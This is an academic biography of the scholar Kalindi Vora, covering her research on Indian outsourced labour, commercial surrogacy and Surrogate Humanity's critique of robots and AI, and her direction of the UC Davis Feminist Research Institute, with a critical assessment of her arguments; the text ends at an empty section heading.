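# Kalindi Vora: An Academic Biography

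## Training and the UC San Diego years, to 2017

Kalindi Vora is a feminist scholar of science and technology who writes about people whose work sustains other people's lives, first in Indian call centres and surrogacy clinics and later in robotics, artificial intelligence and medicine. Vora, who uses she and they pronouns, taught at the University of California (UC) San Diego from 2009 to 2017 and at UC Davis from 2017 to 2021. They have since been a professor of Ethnicity, Race and Migration and of Women's, Gender and Sexuality Studies at Yale.

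Most of this work belongs to science and technology studies (STS), the study of how society shapes science and technology and is shaped by them. Feminist STS scholars study how gender, along with race, class and empire, influences what people research, build and count as knowledge. One working in a fertility clinic might ask who first described a womb as a vacant room, and who gains when a patient comes to believe it. Vora's first faculty post was in ethnic studies, a US university field that covers race, colonialism and migration and grew out of the student movements of the late 1960s.

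### Education

Vora earned a BA in religion and music from Wesleyan University in 1998 and an MA in cultural anthropology from the University of Hawai'i at Manoa in 2002, according to Vora's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). While in Hawai'i, they also held a fellowship for an advanced Hindi course. They completed a PhD in History of Consciousness at UC Santa Cruz in 2007, with feminist studies as a second field. History of Consciousness is an interdisciplinary humanities programme in which doctoral students use philosophy, history, political theory and anthropology to study a problem they choose.

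Vora had three supervisors there. James Clifford is a historian of anthropology known for asking how anthropologists write about other people, and on what authority. In Postmodern Culture (2013), Michael Malouf dates the popularity of "creolization", a word for the cultural mixing that comes with globalisation, to a remark Clifford made in 1988. Donna Haraway, who trained as a biologist, wrote the "Cyborg Manifesto", an essay that treats the line between organism and machine as a political question, and she has influenced feminist STS considerably. Neferti Tadiar writes about literature, migration and labour in the Philippines, and about "feminized" labour, work that a society marks as women's work and values accordingly.

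The CV does not list the dissertation's title. The dissertation was probably on a subject close to that of Vora's first book, since Vora did fieldwork on India's technology industries between 2004 and 2006, held a research fellowship from the American Institute of Indian Studies in 2005, and was lecturing on "Global IT in Bangalore" by January 2008.

Vora then held a President's Postdoctoral Fellowship in the anthropology department at UC Berkeley, under Aihwa Ong. Ong studies how governments and markets in Asia sort people by their usefulness and their freedom to move. Her later book *Fungible Life* is about bioscience in Singapore. In a review, Ho notes Ong's worry that highly skilled scientists will use the city as a stepping stone to somewhere else, an opportunity most of the people Vora studied did not have.

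### The post at San Diego

Vora joined UC San Diego's Department of Ethnic Studies as an assistant professor in July 2009, became an associate professor in July 2015 and served as vice-chair in 2016–17. She was also affiliated with critical gender studies and science studies. An early biography on the website of The Scholar & Feminist Online, a Barnard College journal, gives the working title of her book in progress as *Life Support: Vital Exchange Between India and the U.S.* Much of the book first appeared in articles on kidney selling (2009), call centres (2010) and surrogacy (2009, 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014). Her first joint projects with Neda Atanasoski, then at UC Santa Cruz, also date from these years.

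### *Life Support*

In a statement for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), a scholarly association in STS, Vora traced the project to news of kidney selling in India (*Carson Prize 2018*, 2018). Vora was reading theories of how largely unseen labour produces the world when news came that more and more people in India were selling a kidney because they could no longer sell their work. Brokers took the kidneys to the Gulf states, Europe and the US, where more mobile Indian workers were also trying to go.

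Vora's 2009 article *Others' Organs* examines how a kidney came to be seen as something a person can spare. It draws on fieldwork by the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen in a South Indian village with so many kidney sellers that it was nicknamed "Kidneyvakkam". Surgeons once needed a close biological match, usually a relative. The drug cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune response, let them use much more distant matches, including strangers. Transplants made it possible to think of the second kidney as extra, and people sold theirs because they were in debt. Vora also cites a 2002 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which found that almost all the sellers had sold because of debt and that most were still in debt afterwards. Their family income had fallen by a third, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling a kidney.

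Vora compares this with the case of Sri Lankan women who leave home to do domestic work in the Gulf. In their case, a family member counts as spare, and she takes her care abroad, putting attention and feeling into somebody else's household. An important difference for Vora is that a transplanted kidney loses all trace of its origin and becomes part of a life that its new society values in full, while the domestic worker remains visibly foreign and is never valued in full.

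Both cases are examples of biocapital, which means living bodies and their capacities treated as a source of economic value. Vora uses the term "vital energy" for what passes from one person to another in these cases. The 4S prize committee described this as people's ability to form relationships that help sustain one another. Vora's own phrase, quoted by Trung Nguyen in *Review of Life Support*, is the "substance of activity that produces life". The term is useful because it is broad enough to cover a pregnancy, a kidney and a patient voice on the telephone, but this breadth also makes it difficult.

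Vora proposed rethinking Marx's labour theory of value to include care and body parts, and suggested that some value may circulate "outside the logic of capital". In *A Brief Reply to Kalindi Vora’s “Others’ Organs”*, the Marxist critic Neil Larsen answered that this is an oxymoron. For Marx, value is socially necessary labour time, and capital is the circuit in which money is used to buy commodities in order to make more money. Something outside that circuit may be precious, but it isn't value. On this view, a kidney has a price but no value, and a debtor sells one because nobody wants to buy their labour any longer.

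Larsen's reading of Marx is the more accurate one. The objection weakens the underlying observation less, because one person's body or care sustains a stranger far away whatever one calls the thing transferred. Vora kept the wider usage despite the objection. Nguyen, a sympathetic reader who was then a doctoral student in History of Consciousness, takes vital energy in the book to be the actual content of what Marx describes as value and exchange, which is the kind of supplement Larsen had ruled out.

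The University of Minnesota Press published Vora's *Life Support: Biocapital and the New History of Outsourced Labor* in April 2015. According to the publisher's description, the book's central claim is that people in India sustain American lives through outsourced labour, to the detriment of their own. The description lists domestic work and organ selling among the cases, but the chapters focus more on newer industries. After an opening chapter of theory, Vora discusses call-centre agents, IT professionals and surrogates in turn.

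A call centre agent's job is to soothe customers in a rich country. Agents play the part of someone living in the US and keep the hours of the customer's time zone, which pulls them out of step with the people around them. The harm to Indian programmers is less obvious. Vora argues that training and contracts deny them a chance at the creative part of the job by holding them to routine, replaceable tasks, so that they don't compete with the inventive work that firms keep in the global north.

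In *Research Interests*, a page from the San Diego years, Vora describes the method as combining ethnography (research by observing and talking to people where they live or work) with literary and cultural studies. The mixture varies a lot from chapter to chapter. The call-centre chapter relies mainly on a play and on another researcher's ethnography, although anthropologists had by then written a good deal about Indian call centres. One reviewer found too little data to support so much theory. The reviewer also thought that Vora made the programmers all seem alike and had not shown in what sense call-centre work is "gendered" when at least half the workforce is male.

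Vora's aim partly justifies using a play as evidence. They compare unlike jobs to find a concept that no single job would suggest, and a play can help with that. But a play can't show how common an experience is, and the claim that call-centre workers lose their own social lives to the job is partly a claim about how common that is. The surrogacy chapter is much more convincing, and even the critical reviewer admired it, because it draws on Vora's first-hand observations.

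The 4S committee narrowed a field of 113 to a shortlist of 13, then chose the book for the 2018 Rachel Carson Prize. It praised the juxtaposition that had troubled the reviewer. By then Vora had moved to UC Davis. GESDA, a Geneva science-policy foundation, mistakenly states in its online profile *Kalindi Vora* that the book won the 4S Bernal Prize. The Bernal honours a person's contribution to the field, and it went that year to Trevor Pinch of Cornell, as Klett records in *2018 Bernal Prize winner* (2018).

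### Inside the surrogacy clinic

In early 2008, Vora observed and conducted interviews at a fertility clinic in northern India that arranged commercial gestational surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to carry a pregnancy for other intended parents. Vora talked to doctors, technicians, office staff, commissioning parents, and current and former surrogates. *Medicine, Markets and the Pregnant Body* (2010) describes how the clinic worked. In the articles, it is called the Manushi clinic, and all names and locations are changed.

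The clinic occupied an outbuilding of a hospital in a small city. Foreign clients sat on cushioned chairs in a director's office, while local patients waited barefoot on plastic ones in a tiled hall. About fifty surrogate pregnancies were under way at any time, the most the clinic could manage, and up to 500 women were on the waiting list to become surrogates, according to Vora's *Experimental Sociality and Gestational Surrogacy in the Indian ART Clinic* (2014). (ART stands for assisted reproductive technology.) A surrogate had to be married and under 40, with at least one child and her husband's permission. The embryo came from the intended mother's egg or a donor's, never the surrogate's. Clients paid roughly $20,000 in all. The surrogate usually received between $5,000 and $7,000 of this, and the higher amount equalled eight or nine years of regular income.

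The staff first taught the women to think of the womb as a spare room in a house, where someone else's baby stays for a while. They said the women would not bond with the baby because it would not look like them. The lesson was partly meant to reassure the women that the procedure involved nothing sexual, since neighbours might well assume that it did. Vora argues that the lesson also serves an economic purpose. If genes make a parent and the womb is only a space, then pregnancy becomes a service with a fee and an end date, and the client owes nothing further once the baby arrives.

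It is not clear that anyone fully believed it. Women who had given birth said they missed the infants. Many described surrogacy in religious terms, as giving a childless couple something that usually only a god can give, and said this mattered more to them than the money. Yet when Vora asked one former surrogate whether she would want her daughters to do the same, the woman immediately said no; she had done it so that her children would never have to.

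Some clients also treated the womb as more than an empty room. One British Indian couple, high-caste Gujarati Hindus, had chosen the clinic because they wanted a child who was Indian and vegetarian from conception, so the surrogate's own body and diet mattered to them. A staff member told Vora unofficially that the directors picked egg donors with light skin and eyes for foreign parents.

The surrogates and the parents disagreed most sharply about what would happen afterwards. Several surrogates expected the parents to feel a lasting duty towards them, like that of a patron towards a client in parts of South Asia, and to send gifts or help with their own children's schooling. They knew that most earlier surrogates had received a few telephone calls and then heard nothing more. The parents saw the distance as one of India's attractions, and thought of the fee itself as the good they were doing.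 Vora suggests that a surrogate who might seem to the parents to be angling for more money may also be insisting that no fee can settle a debt of this kind. In *Potential, Risk, and Return in Transnational Indian Gestational Surrogacy* (2013), Vora argues more generally that technology and inequality together turn a poor woman's body into something that could yield a future return. The process also unsettles the participants' understanding of bodies and relationships, which leaves some surrogates room to work towards a return of their own.

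During the pregnancy most of the women lived in hostels near the clinic, at the parents' expense, and saw their husbands and children once a week. Some compared the hostel to the student dormitory they had never had the chance to live in, and one dreaded leaving her "sisters". Vora draws on Tadiar to explain how this friendship both kept the women where the clinic could watch them and gave them a place to talk about the work in terms the clinic hadn't supplied. But she also cites Sheela Saravanan's case studies of four surrogates at a similar clinic, which found power struggles and considerable grief at giving up the child.

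The clinic offers little financial evidence that this work sustains other lives to the detriment of the worker's own, and in that respect surrogacy looks quite unlike kidney selling. Vora's case rests on how the clinic and the law divided the risks. Surrogates had no long-term health cover and no say over caesareans or the reduction of a multiple pregnancy beyond agreeing to the clinic's general policy, and some clients came to India because doctors there would transfer more embryos at once. The evidence comes from a single clinic and from women its staff had coached. Vora accepts this limit and makes no claims about anyone's life outside the clinic.

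Around 2016 Vora was planning a separate book on surrogacy called *Experimental Sociality*, according to a biography from the Feminist Media Studio in Montreal. Vora instead published *Reimagining Reproduction*, which collects the surrogacy articles from 2009 onwards and adds a new introduction and a conclusion titled "After the Housewife", also the title of a 2019 essay. Vora's CV dates the book to 2023, and the paperback followed in August 2024.

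The commercial surrogacy that Vora studied in India is now illegal. When she did the fieldwork, India had only voluntary guidelines, and a bill first drafted in 2008 had still not passed by March 2012. The Surrogacy (Regulation) Act of December 2021 made commercial surrogacy a crime and allowed only altruistic surrogacy, for certain clients and without compensation for the surrogate, as CASTAC's *Criminality, Risk, and Labor* explains. The same anthropology blog's field report, CASTAC (2026), describes paid surrogacy continuing on a smaller scale through underground networks. Fewer women come forward because they fear the criminal law, and the open links between clinics, agents and surrogates have mostly gone, so intended parents now have to find a surrogate themselves.

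## The collaboration with Neda Atanasoski, from 2010

Vora wrote most of their early work on robots and AI with Neda Atanasoski, a scholar of race, gender and war. Atanasoski was at UC Santa Cruz when they began and for at least a decade afterwards. She now chairs the women's, gender and sexuality studies department at the University of Maryland, College Park, and helps direct education at the university's AI institute. In *Rethinking Creepy Technology with Nassim Parvin and Neda Atanasoski*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she traced her interest in technology to her first book, *Humanitarian Violence* (2013). While writing it, she wondered how anyone could call drones humanitarian weapons, as people did during NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia and Kosovo. Vora came to technology through research on outsourced work, and the pair's joint book has chapters on both war and outsourced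 work.

### From revolution to robots

Vora and Atanasoski's first project together was a working group called "Imperial Legacies, Post-socialist Contexts". The UC Humanities Research Institute, which funds groups of scholars from across the university's campuses, gave it $10,000 in 2010. The group met at Santa Cruz, at San Diego and twice online. A residential group followed in 2011–12, with $80,000 in funding and the subtitle "History, Ethics and Difference in a Neoliberal Age". According to Vora's CV, she and Atanasoski led it jointly.

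"Postsocialist" usually describes the countries of Eastern Europe after their communist governments fell, but Atanasoski and Vora use it for a condition of the whole world. Socialists and anticolonial movements had once given people a fairly definite idea of what a revolution would be, and that idea lost much of its influence after the Cold War. People kept using the word "revolution", but increasingly to describe technology. On a San Diego web page from around 2015, Vora presented the joint project as a study of "network" and "revolution" in the postsocialist era. The planned topics were war, life-extending medicine and the politics of dissent, with no mention of robots.

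The working titles changed gradually. In 2013 Vora gave a paper on "Postsocialist Debt", and a San Diego research grant for 2014–15 was for "Surrogate Humanity". In 2016 Vora gave a conference paper about robots at work with the subtitle "A Postsocialist Revolution of Things", which seems to combine both projects. In March 2018 the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a Berlin arts centre, announced the forthcoming book with the subtitle "Race, Technoliberalism and the Engineering of Contested Futures". A year later the subtitle was "Race, Robots, and the Politics of Technological Futures".

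Atanasoski explained the connection simply in a 2023 article in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, *Panel discusses intersections between robots, race, hierarchy*. She said the book began with the question of how people think about political revolution when they now seem to look to technology for one.

Atanasoski and Vora first set out their answer in *Surrogate Humanity* (2015), an article in the journal *Catalyst* that shares its main title with their later book. They start from the social theorist Jeremy Rifkin's prediction that networks of connected machines would make many goods nearly free and release hundreds of millions of people from paid work. They then look at which people he expects the machines to replace. One of Rifkin's examples is a Philips factory in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms helped a tenth as many workers match the output of a Chinese plant. Another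 is a joke by Terry Gou, head of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, that he would rather have a million robots than his million workers, because people are animals and managing a million animals gave him a headache.

They contrast Rifkin with Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation. Fanon thought that a revolution would first change who counted as human, and that a crisis in capitalism could follow. Rifkin reverses the order. In his account, machines arrive, capitalism fades, and then a new human consciousness emerges. His version doesn't require anyone who already counts as fully human to give anything up, and robots can't go on strike to demand it.

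Vora and Atanasoski remained interested in revolution. In 2018 they edited an issue of the journal *Social Identities* called "Postsocialist Politics and the Ends of Revolution", which Routledge reissued as a book in 2022. They also wrote the introduction to a 2018 section of *Catalyst* on whiteness and technoscience. Vora had organised a double panel on the same subject at the 2017 4S meeting in Boston.

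### The argument of *Surrogate Humanity*

Duke University Press published the book in March 2019. According to a note on Vora's CV, the names are listed alphabetically, and both authors contributed equally to conceiving the book, gathering and analysing the material, and writing the text. Without this note, readers in many fields would assume that the first author led the work.

In Vora's earlier research, a surrogate was a woman carrying a child for someone else. Here the word covers anyone, or anything, whose work lets another person be free. Atanasoski and Vora take this sense from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of American slavery who describes how the enslaved person served as a substitute self for the master. The argument goes roughly as follows:

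1. Liberal thinkers since the Enlightenment have pictured the fully human person as free and self-governing.
2. In practice, that person's freedom depended on people who did the necessary work and were not free in the same way, such as slaves, servants and wives.
3. This dependence also helped decide who counted as human, because people recognised the free man by contrast with those who served him.
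4. Engineers and investors now offer machines for the servant's place, and the tasks they choose already had low standing, partly because of who did them.
5. A machine in the servant's place leaves the place itself intact. Its owner goes on being free in the old sense, by commanding something that cannot refuse.
6. Automation will therefore not end racial and gendered hierarchy by itself, and the promise that it will makes the hierarchy harder to see.

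Atanasoski and Vora call what happens in steps 3 to 5 the "surrogate human effect": machines that stand in for devalued workers also define who counts as fully human and free. *Disenchanting Technoliberalism* (Schnepf 2021) quotes a line from the introduction, "the liberal subject is an effect of the surrogate relation". In a short essay in *BAR Book Forum*, published the same year as the book, they call the effect a "racial grammar", presumably because people can follow a grammar without knowing its rules.

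The promise in step 6 is "technoliberalism", the belief that technology will free everyone by doing away with work, and that racial and other social differences will then cease to matter. Atanasoski and Vora say that it hides the unequal labour it depends on. They rely on racial capitalism, the thesis that capitalism depends on racial hierarchy to make some people's work cheap.

Steps 1 and 2 are familiar history, but a record of free men depending on slaves doesn't prove that freedom must always need someone unfree. Atanasoski and Vora need the stronger claim, because they hold that there is no liberal subject outside the relation to a surrogate. Someone could accept the whole record and still welcome machines because, for the first time, nobody has to be the servant, which is more or less what technoliberals conclude. So the book's case rests mostly on steps 4 and 5.

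### A worked case: Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace for very small jobs, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside. A retailer might want to know which of its products are similar so that it can show shoppers "similar items". If writing a program to do this would take too long, the retailer can break the work into thousands of tiny tasks and post each with a price. People around the world do the tasks, Amazon takes a percentage, and the answers come back almost as fast as if a computer had produced them. Amazon's slogan for the service was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", and Jeff Bezos called it "humans-as-a-service".

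Atanasoski and Vora pair it with Alfred, an American start-up that won a technology blog's competition in 2014. For $99 a month, subscribers got someone to organise their cleaning, laundry and shopping while they were out. Every worker was called Alfred. Subscribers could send a photograph of their house keys for copying and never meet anyone. One journalist worried about unfair labour practices before trying the service, then decided that coming home to finished errands sounded too good to refuse. Her reaction helps explain why the companies hide the worker, since people who would feel uneasy about having a butler can enjoy a service that seems to run by itself.

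Atanasoski and Vora call it "insufficient" to show the public who is doing the work, because this leaves unasked why people thought these tasks suitable for a machine. They call the work "racialized" because it supports an idea of freedom and leisure that comes from empire. They don't claim that only Black, brown or Asian people do such jobs.

This is a much wider use of the word than most readers will expect, and it makes the claim difficult to check. For example, Atanasoski and Vora treat Gou's joke about animals as the most explicit statement of racialised replaceability, but Gou is Taiwanese and most of his workers were Chinese. An employer's contempt for his workforce would explain the joke just as well.

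### Reviews and objections

Most reviewers liked the book. J. D. Schnepf, writing in *Contemporary Literature*, was impressed that the idea of surrogacy fits everything from a Westinghouse "mechanical servant" to Alexa, military drones and sex robots, and took this as a sign that the idea is robust. It could equally be a sign that the authors never chose a case that might have counted against them. A dishwasher does dull work that women used to do unpaid, and it can't refuse. If owning one reproduces the relation between master and servant, that relation doesn't mean very much; if it doesn't, the authors need to explain what a robot adds that a dishwasher lacks.

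Duke's page for Atanasoski and Vora (2019), *Surrogate Humanity*, quotes other reviews, naturally favourable ones. Danya Glabau, in *BioSocieties*, describes a "rapid tour" of six technological settings and a provocative demonstration of what STS and critical race theory can do together. J. Jesse Ramírez, in *American Quarterly*, says the main contribution is the claim that liberal humanism, with its racial hierarchies, shapes how people imagine automation. I would also emphasise that claim if I had to defend the book, because the book's evidence mostly concerns what people imagine.

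Chad Wilson, in the *Journal of American Culture*, wanted more about resistance, which appears only briefly at the end of each chapter. The examples are mostly works of art. Kelly Dobson's *Omo* is a green ball that swells and shrinks with the rhythm of the person holding it, and in *Drone Selfies*, by the art group IOCOSE, drones photograph themselves in a mirror. Kang (2022), in *Surrogate Humanity*, reads the book as a search for other ways for people and machines to relate. The search is odd in one respect, because according to the epilogue's title there is no such thing as a feminist AI, though Vora gave at least two talks called "Feminist AI" in 2021.

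Vora joined a Cambridge reading group for a discussion in February 2021. According to the summary in the University of Cambridge's *Surrogate Humanity* (2021), Jenny Carla Moran asked what problems might arise from treating an object as an "Other", a term scholars normally use for people a society excludes. Sarah Dillon asked whether technoliberalism's racial grammar applies worldwide.

The book has a decent reply to Moran. It is about the human whom the relation produces, so its argument doesn't depend on the machine suffering or having any inner life. Dillon's question is harder to answer. The historical chapters are about the United States, where slavery and the civil rights movement give "racial grammar" a definite meaning. Atanasoski and Vora can point to global supply chains and European empires, but a Japanese or Nigerian robotics firm would need its own historical account.

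### Sex robots and killer robots

Moran's question gets harder when the object is built to resemble a person. The first example in Vora and Atanasoski's *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot* (2020) is Samantha, a silicone prototype by the Barcelona engineer Sergei Santos, with "family", "romantic" and "sexy" modes. Sex with a robot can't produce a child, so it might seem to break the old tie between sex and the family.

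Vora and Atanasoski think it does the reverse. They start from "reproductive labour", a term feminists used in the 1970s and 1980s for the housework, childcare and sex that sustain today's workers and raise the next generation. If one robot provides sex and another cleans the floor, engineers have split the housewife's job into parts, but the household keeps the same expectations about who serves whom.

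They then turn to robots that copy themselves. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that would follow instructions on a tape to build a duplicate of itself from spare parts, then put a copy of the tape into the duplicate. A 2014 newspaper article suggested that such machines could prepare Mars for human settlers. Vora and Atanasoski see in this the colonial habit of treating land as empty and in need of someone to make it productive. They acknowledge that nobody lives on Mars, but answer that settlers have always told themselves the land was empty. That story was wicked because it was false, but it would be true of Mars, so the objection can only be to the habits of mind that people take there with them.

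The best part of the article is about television and film. In the series *Humans*, an android called Niska works in a brothel, kills a customer who asks her to act young and frightened, and later gives herself up for trial. The authorities test whether she is conscious, because only a person can stand trial. Vora and Atanasoski object that her only way out is to prove that she feels as humans do and then ask for rights, and that the plot never raises the possibility of a strike or boycott. They are more interested in Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, who kills her maker, locks up the man who helped her, and shows no wish for human acceptance.

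Vora and Atanasoski don't settle for violence either. Drawing on Haraway, Vora's former supervisor, they recommend fiction that invents worlds with different relations. None of this is evidence about actual robots, and sex robots were still prototypes in 2020. But they are clearly not asking for robot rights, which they think would extend the liberal idea of the person to machines without changing it.

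### Later talks, and AI since the book

In *Surrogate Futures*, a joint Goethe-Institut talk in June 2021, Atanasoski and Vora applied the argument to bias in technology, then a popular subject, and urged people to think beyond bias. A hiring program could treat every applicant alike and still be filling jobs that pay next to nothing.

At the 2023 panel at Brown University, Vora compared the Mine Kafon, a wind-powered device that sets off landmines so that nobody has to walk on them, with Atlas, a Boston Dynamics robot with US military funding. Atlas can cross rough ground, lift heavy loads and get up after a fall. Vora said that robots like Atlas satisfy a fantasy of slave labour because "They cannot rebel." Atanasoski said that designers of social robots drew on Charles Darwin's theory of emotion, in which only white Europeans could control their feelings. As The Brown Daily Herald reported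 it, this sounds like a deliberate choice by engineers, which would need a good deal of evidence. They could more easily have inherited a way of classifying emotions without thinking about its racial ranking.

The panel also discussed ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Vora's CV, which runs to July 2025, lists no joint publication with Atanasoski after the 2022 reissue. Atanasoski collaborated with Nassim Parvin on a 2025 book about "creepy" technology. A conference in Bonn that year still used the phrase "surrogate human effect" in its title.

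AI has changed a great deal since they wrote the book. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people, and has found that this length is growing rapidly. People still produce and label training data, but no one is secretly doing tasks like these for the machine while the customer waits, so the Mechanical Turk picture no longer fits them.

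METR's result doesn't settle the separate claim about whose work people call fit for machines, but it does challenge step 4. In the *BAR Book Forum* essay, Atanasoski and Vora wrote that people imagine technology replacing "only" tasks that are already degraded and racialised. But programming in rich countries has been well paid and much admired. Schnepf's review opens with a 2020 editorial already citing research that people with graduate or professional degrees would be almost four times as exposed to AI as those who had only finished high school.

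Atanasoski and Vora could answer that the line between creative and routine work moves. Once a machine can write code, people may call coding routine and keep the word "creative" for the work that is left. *Life Support* offers some evidence for this. It describes firms that held Indian programmers to routine, replaceable tasks long before a machine could do them. But if any job can count as degraded once a machine can do it, step 4 can never turn out false. To test it, someone would have to record the pay and standing of different kinds of work before automation, then see which kinds were automated first.

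## Directing the Feminist Research Institute at UC Davis, 2017–2021

Vora directed UC Davis's Feminist Research Institute (FRI) from July 2017 to June 2021. They also joined the university in July 2017 as an associate professor of gender, sexuality and women's studies, and became a full professor in July 2019. *Surrogate Humanity* came out during these years, but its work on robots had little to do with the directorship. Vora had until then mostly written about surrogates, call-centre agents and other outsourced workers, whereas as director they had to persuade scientists to work differently.

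### The institute

The FRI was a Special Research Program in the university's Office of Research, separate from Vora's teaching department. Sarah Rebolloso McCullough, the associate director, collaborated with Vora on most of the work described below. In *Kalindi Vora named director of Feminist Research Institute at UC Davis*, McCullough explains that the staff wanted to know how gender, race and other social structures affect the way people design, carry out and interpret research of every kind, including in engineering, law and agriculture. She told The California Aggie, the student newspaper, that she wanted Davis to be "proactively trying to undo systems of gender and racial oppression". The institute also gave seed grants to faculty teams.

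When appointed, Vora told McCullough that "nobody owns the term 'feminist'". Vora said that people who use the word get to define it and don't always agree, which is part of the legacy of women of colour feminism. Vora wanted the institute to serve anyone who considered their research feminist, and to be a place to work out what that meant. This was practical because the director needed engineers to come to meetings, but it left unclear what the institute would turn away.

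The institute was small. According to Vora's CV, the only source for these figures, it had an annual budget of $500,000 and four staff reporting to the director, and Vora raised the money for two posts and filled them. The CV also gives a total of twelve grant proposals, six of them successful, but its list of the six includes a $10,000 award called "Beyond Health" twice, so it contains only five different awards. The sixth may be a $100,000 grant from 2018 that appears elsewhere in the CV. The two largest awards on the list are $500,000 to train scientists and $310,000 for Vora's own research on autoimmune illness.

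### Asking Different Questions

The $500,000 came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Vora and McCullough led the project with Sara Giordano, a colleague in Vora's department who has a PhD in neuroscience. They called it "Asking Different Questions", after an essay by the feminist scholar Deboleena Roy.

According to Alston-Stepnitz's *Asking Different Questions* (2019), the project's hypothesis was that new research questions would change both what scientists find out and who becomes a scientist. Vora, McCullough and Giordano explain the reasoning in *Asking Different Questions in STEM Research* (2022). Universities recruit women and Black, Latinx and Indigenous researchers and then fail to keep them. Open sexism and racism are part of the reason, but Vora and colleagues assume that these students also leave because the questions they want to ask are often not the ones their field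 treats as proper. A field that accepted a wider range of questions might keep more of these students. It might also get more accurate results, because people with different backgrounds notice different assumptions.

The three leaders held a kick-off workshop in February 2019. A working group met for ten weeks that spring, with members from departments as different as mechanical engineering, plant sciences and Native American studies. They listed the obstacles they faced, including funding, hierarchy and the rules for promotion. They also wrote a story together in which robot bees learn from real ones until renegade feminist bees intervene.

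Vora taught a graduate seminar based on this work in winter 2020. The main series began online that autumn with a workshop that drew nearly 200 people, according to the Feminist Research Institute's *Asking Different Questions*. It was meant for PhD students, but professors and professional researchers came too. Each of the eight sessions lasted an hour to an hour and a half and included some teaching, a case from science and small-group discussion. One session was about the metaphors scientists use, and another was about how to study race and sex without treating social categories as biological ones. In a session on politics, participants discussed the Thirty Meter Telescope, which astronomers want to build on Mauna Kea, a mountain in Hawai'i that many Native Hawaiians hold sacred.

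The main idea comes from Donna Haraway, one of Vora's doctoral supervisors. Haraway argues that every observer sees from somewhere, so a single researcher can only have a "partial perspective". Vora and colleagues combine this with standpoint theory, which holds that people at the bottom of an arrangement often understand things about it that the people in charge miss. Participants were supposed to take their own project and ask:

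- What is the history of this question, and does it still affect the field?
- What does the question assume?
- Who bears the costs of the research, and who benefits?
- How does the culture of the laboratory influence the results?

Students who took the ten-week seminar also designed a research project along these lines, then taught part of the material to their classmates. Two first-year PhD students in environmental science wrote a one-hour class for the following year's incoming students. They chose first-years because new students were still free to change their methods.

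### How a question changes

The clearest example comes from a later version for medical researchers, which Novella, Sigala and colleagues (2025) describe in *Asking Different Questions*. McCullough was a co-author, but Vora was not.

If a drug trial cannot enrol enough Black patients, the team running it will probably ask how to win their trust. This approach treats the patients as the problem, so the team tends to respond with education and persuasion. In the training, the researchers first learn how medical research has devalued Black communities. They then ask what their institution has done to show that it now deserves trust. This makes the hospital responsible for admitting past harm, dealing with present inequities and giving the community some say in what gets studied.

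Novella and colleagues cite a project in which community health workers asked people what they needed, referred them to medical and social services, and gave them links to relevant studies. As a result, more people joined trials, particularly Black men.

The example works well because the new question leads to something a hospital can check, namely whether enrolment rises. But it changes less than the programme's name suggests. The team recruits patients differently, while the drug and the medical question stay the same. Vora had also worked on the subject, publishing "Why Calls to Diversify Trial Populations Fall Short" in 2021 with the anthropologist Saiba Varma and three others.

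### The evaluations

According to the National Science Foundation's summary of the award, the team planned to test the programme by measuring students' attitudes before and after the training, holding focus groups, analysing students' written reflections and observing team projects. It would also compare three ways of delivering the material: the seminar, separate short sessions, and training professors to teach it themselves.

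Vora and colleagues reported much more limited results in 2022. In a survey from the first year, 55 per cent of participants said they were under-represented in their field. Everyone who came to the early sessions planned to come again, and 89 per cent would recommend the training to a colleague. The same percentage planned to act on it. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and there was no comparison group or measurement beforehand. The participants were also already sympathetic, because the team had recruited people interested in diversity. One professor planned to bring Indigenous science into a microbiology class, and the head of one laboratory decided to make it less hierarchical.

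Novella and colleagues tried three of the original sessions on medical trainees in 2020. Eleven people came to the lecture on making more accurate knowledge, and only four stayed for the discussion. All twelve people who filled in a survey said they would recommend the training, but more than half of those who attended did not fill one in.

The team then wrote three new sessions for medical researchers and ran them in 2022 and 2023. This time trainees had to attend at least one, so the results don't come only from people who were already interested. Nearly all of the 48 participants across the three sessions answered the survey. Most said they had understood the new ideas, and 81 per cent said they could apply the idea of two-way trust to their own research. Trainees were more interested in working with communities than in studying the history behind the problem. In one session, only 39 per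 cent planned to learn more about past inequities. Novella and colleagues note that they surveyed people only after the sessions, at one university, and had no control group.

Neither evaluation followed participants long enough to find out who stayed in science or whether their published work changed, so the original hypothesis is still untested. Novella and colleagues also note that most trainees in the pilot had little control over what they studied, because the heads of their laboratories decided. This is a more basic problem, because if new questions are what will keep people in science, the programme was mainly teaching people who could not choose them.

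### Keller and the egg

Vora argued publicly for the programme in *Evelyn Fox Keller's Research Reminded Us Women Make Science Better*, published in Ms. Magazine in March 2024. Keller, who had died the previous September, trained as a physicist, worked in biology and became a philosopher and historian of science at MIT. She showed that seemingly neutral assumptions in biology could carry ideas about men and women.

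Vora's main example is human conception. For decades, biologists described the sperm as actively finding and penetrating a passive egg. In the mid-1980s, researchers observed that the egg also plays an active part, and others confirmed this into the 1990s. Yet the anthropologist Emily Martin found papers that reported this discovery in one section but still described a forceful sperm and a drifting egg in another. In 2017 and 2019, researchers reported the egg's active role as though it were new. Vora attributes this at least partly to the old metaphor.

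From this Vora concludes that science needs people from varied backgrounds, because they are more likely to question a metaphor that everyone else takes for granted. Vora says this strengthens objectivity rather than rejecting it. They add that students at Davis felt they belonged more in science after learning that diversity could improve it, though Vora gives no figures.

The story is good evidence that a metaphor can persist after findings contradict it. It is weaker evidence for the value of diversity, since Vora doesn't say who worked in the laboratories that noticed the active egg or in those that overlooked it. Keller's claim was more cautious than the essay's headline. According to Veteran Feminists of America's *Obit Evelyn Fox Keller* (2023), she told *The Boston Globe* in 1986 that she was not saying women would do a different kind of science. She claimed that once more women worked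 as scientists, everyone, including men, would be free to work differently.

### Politics in research training

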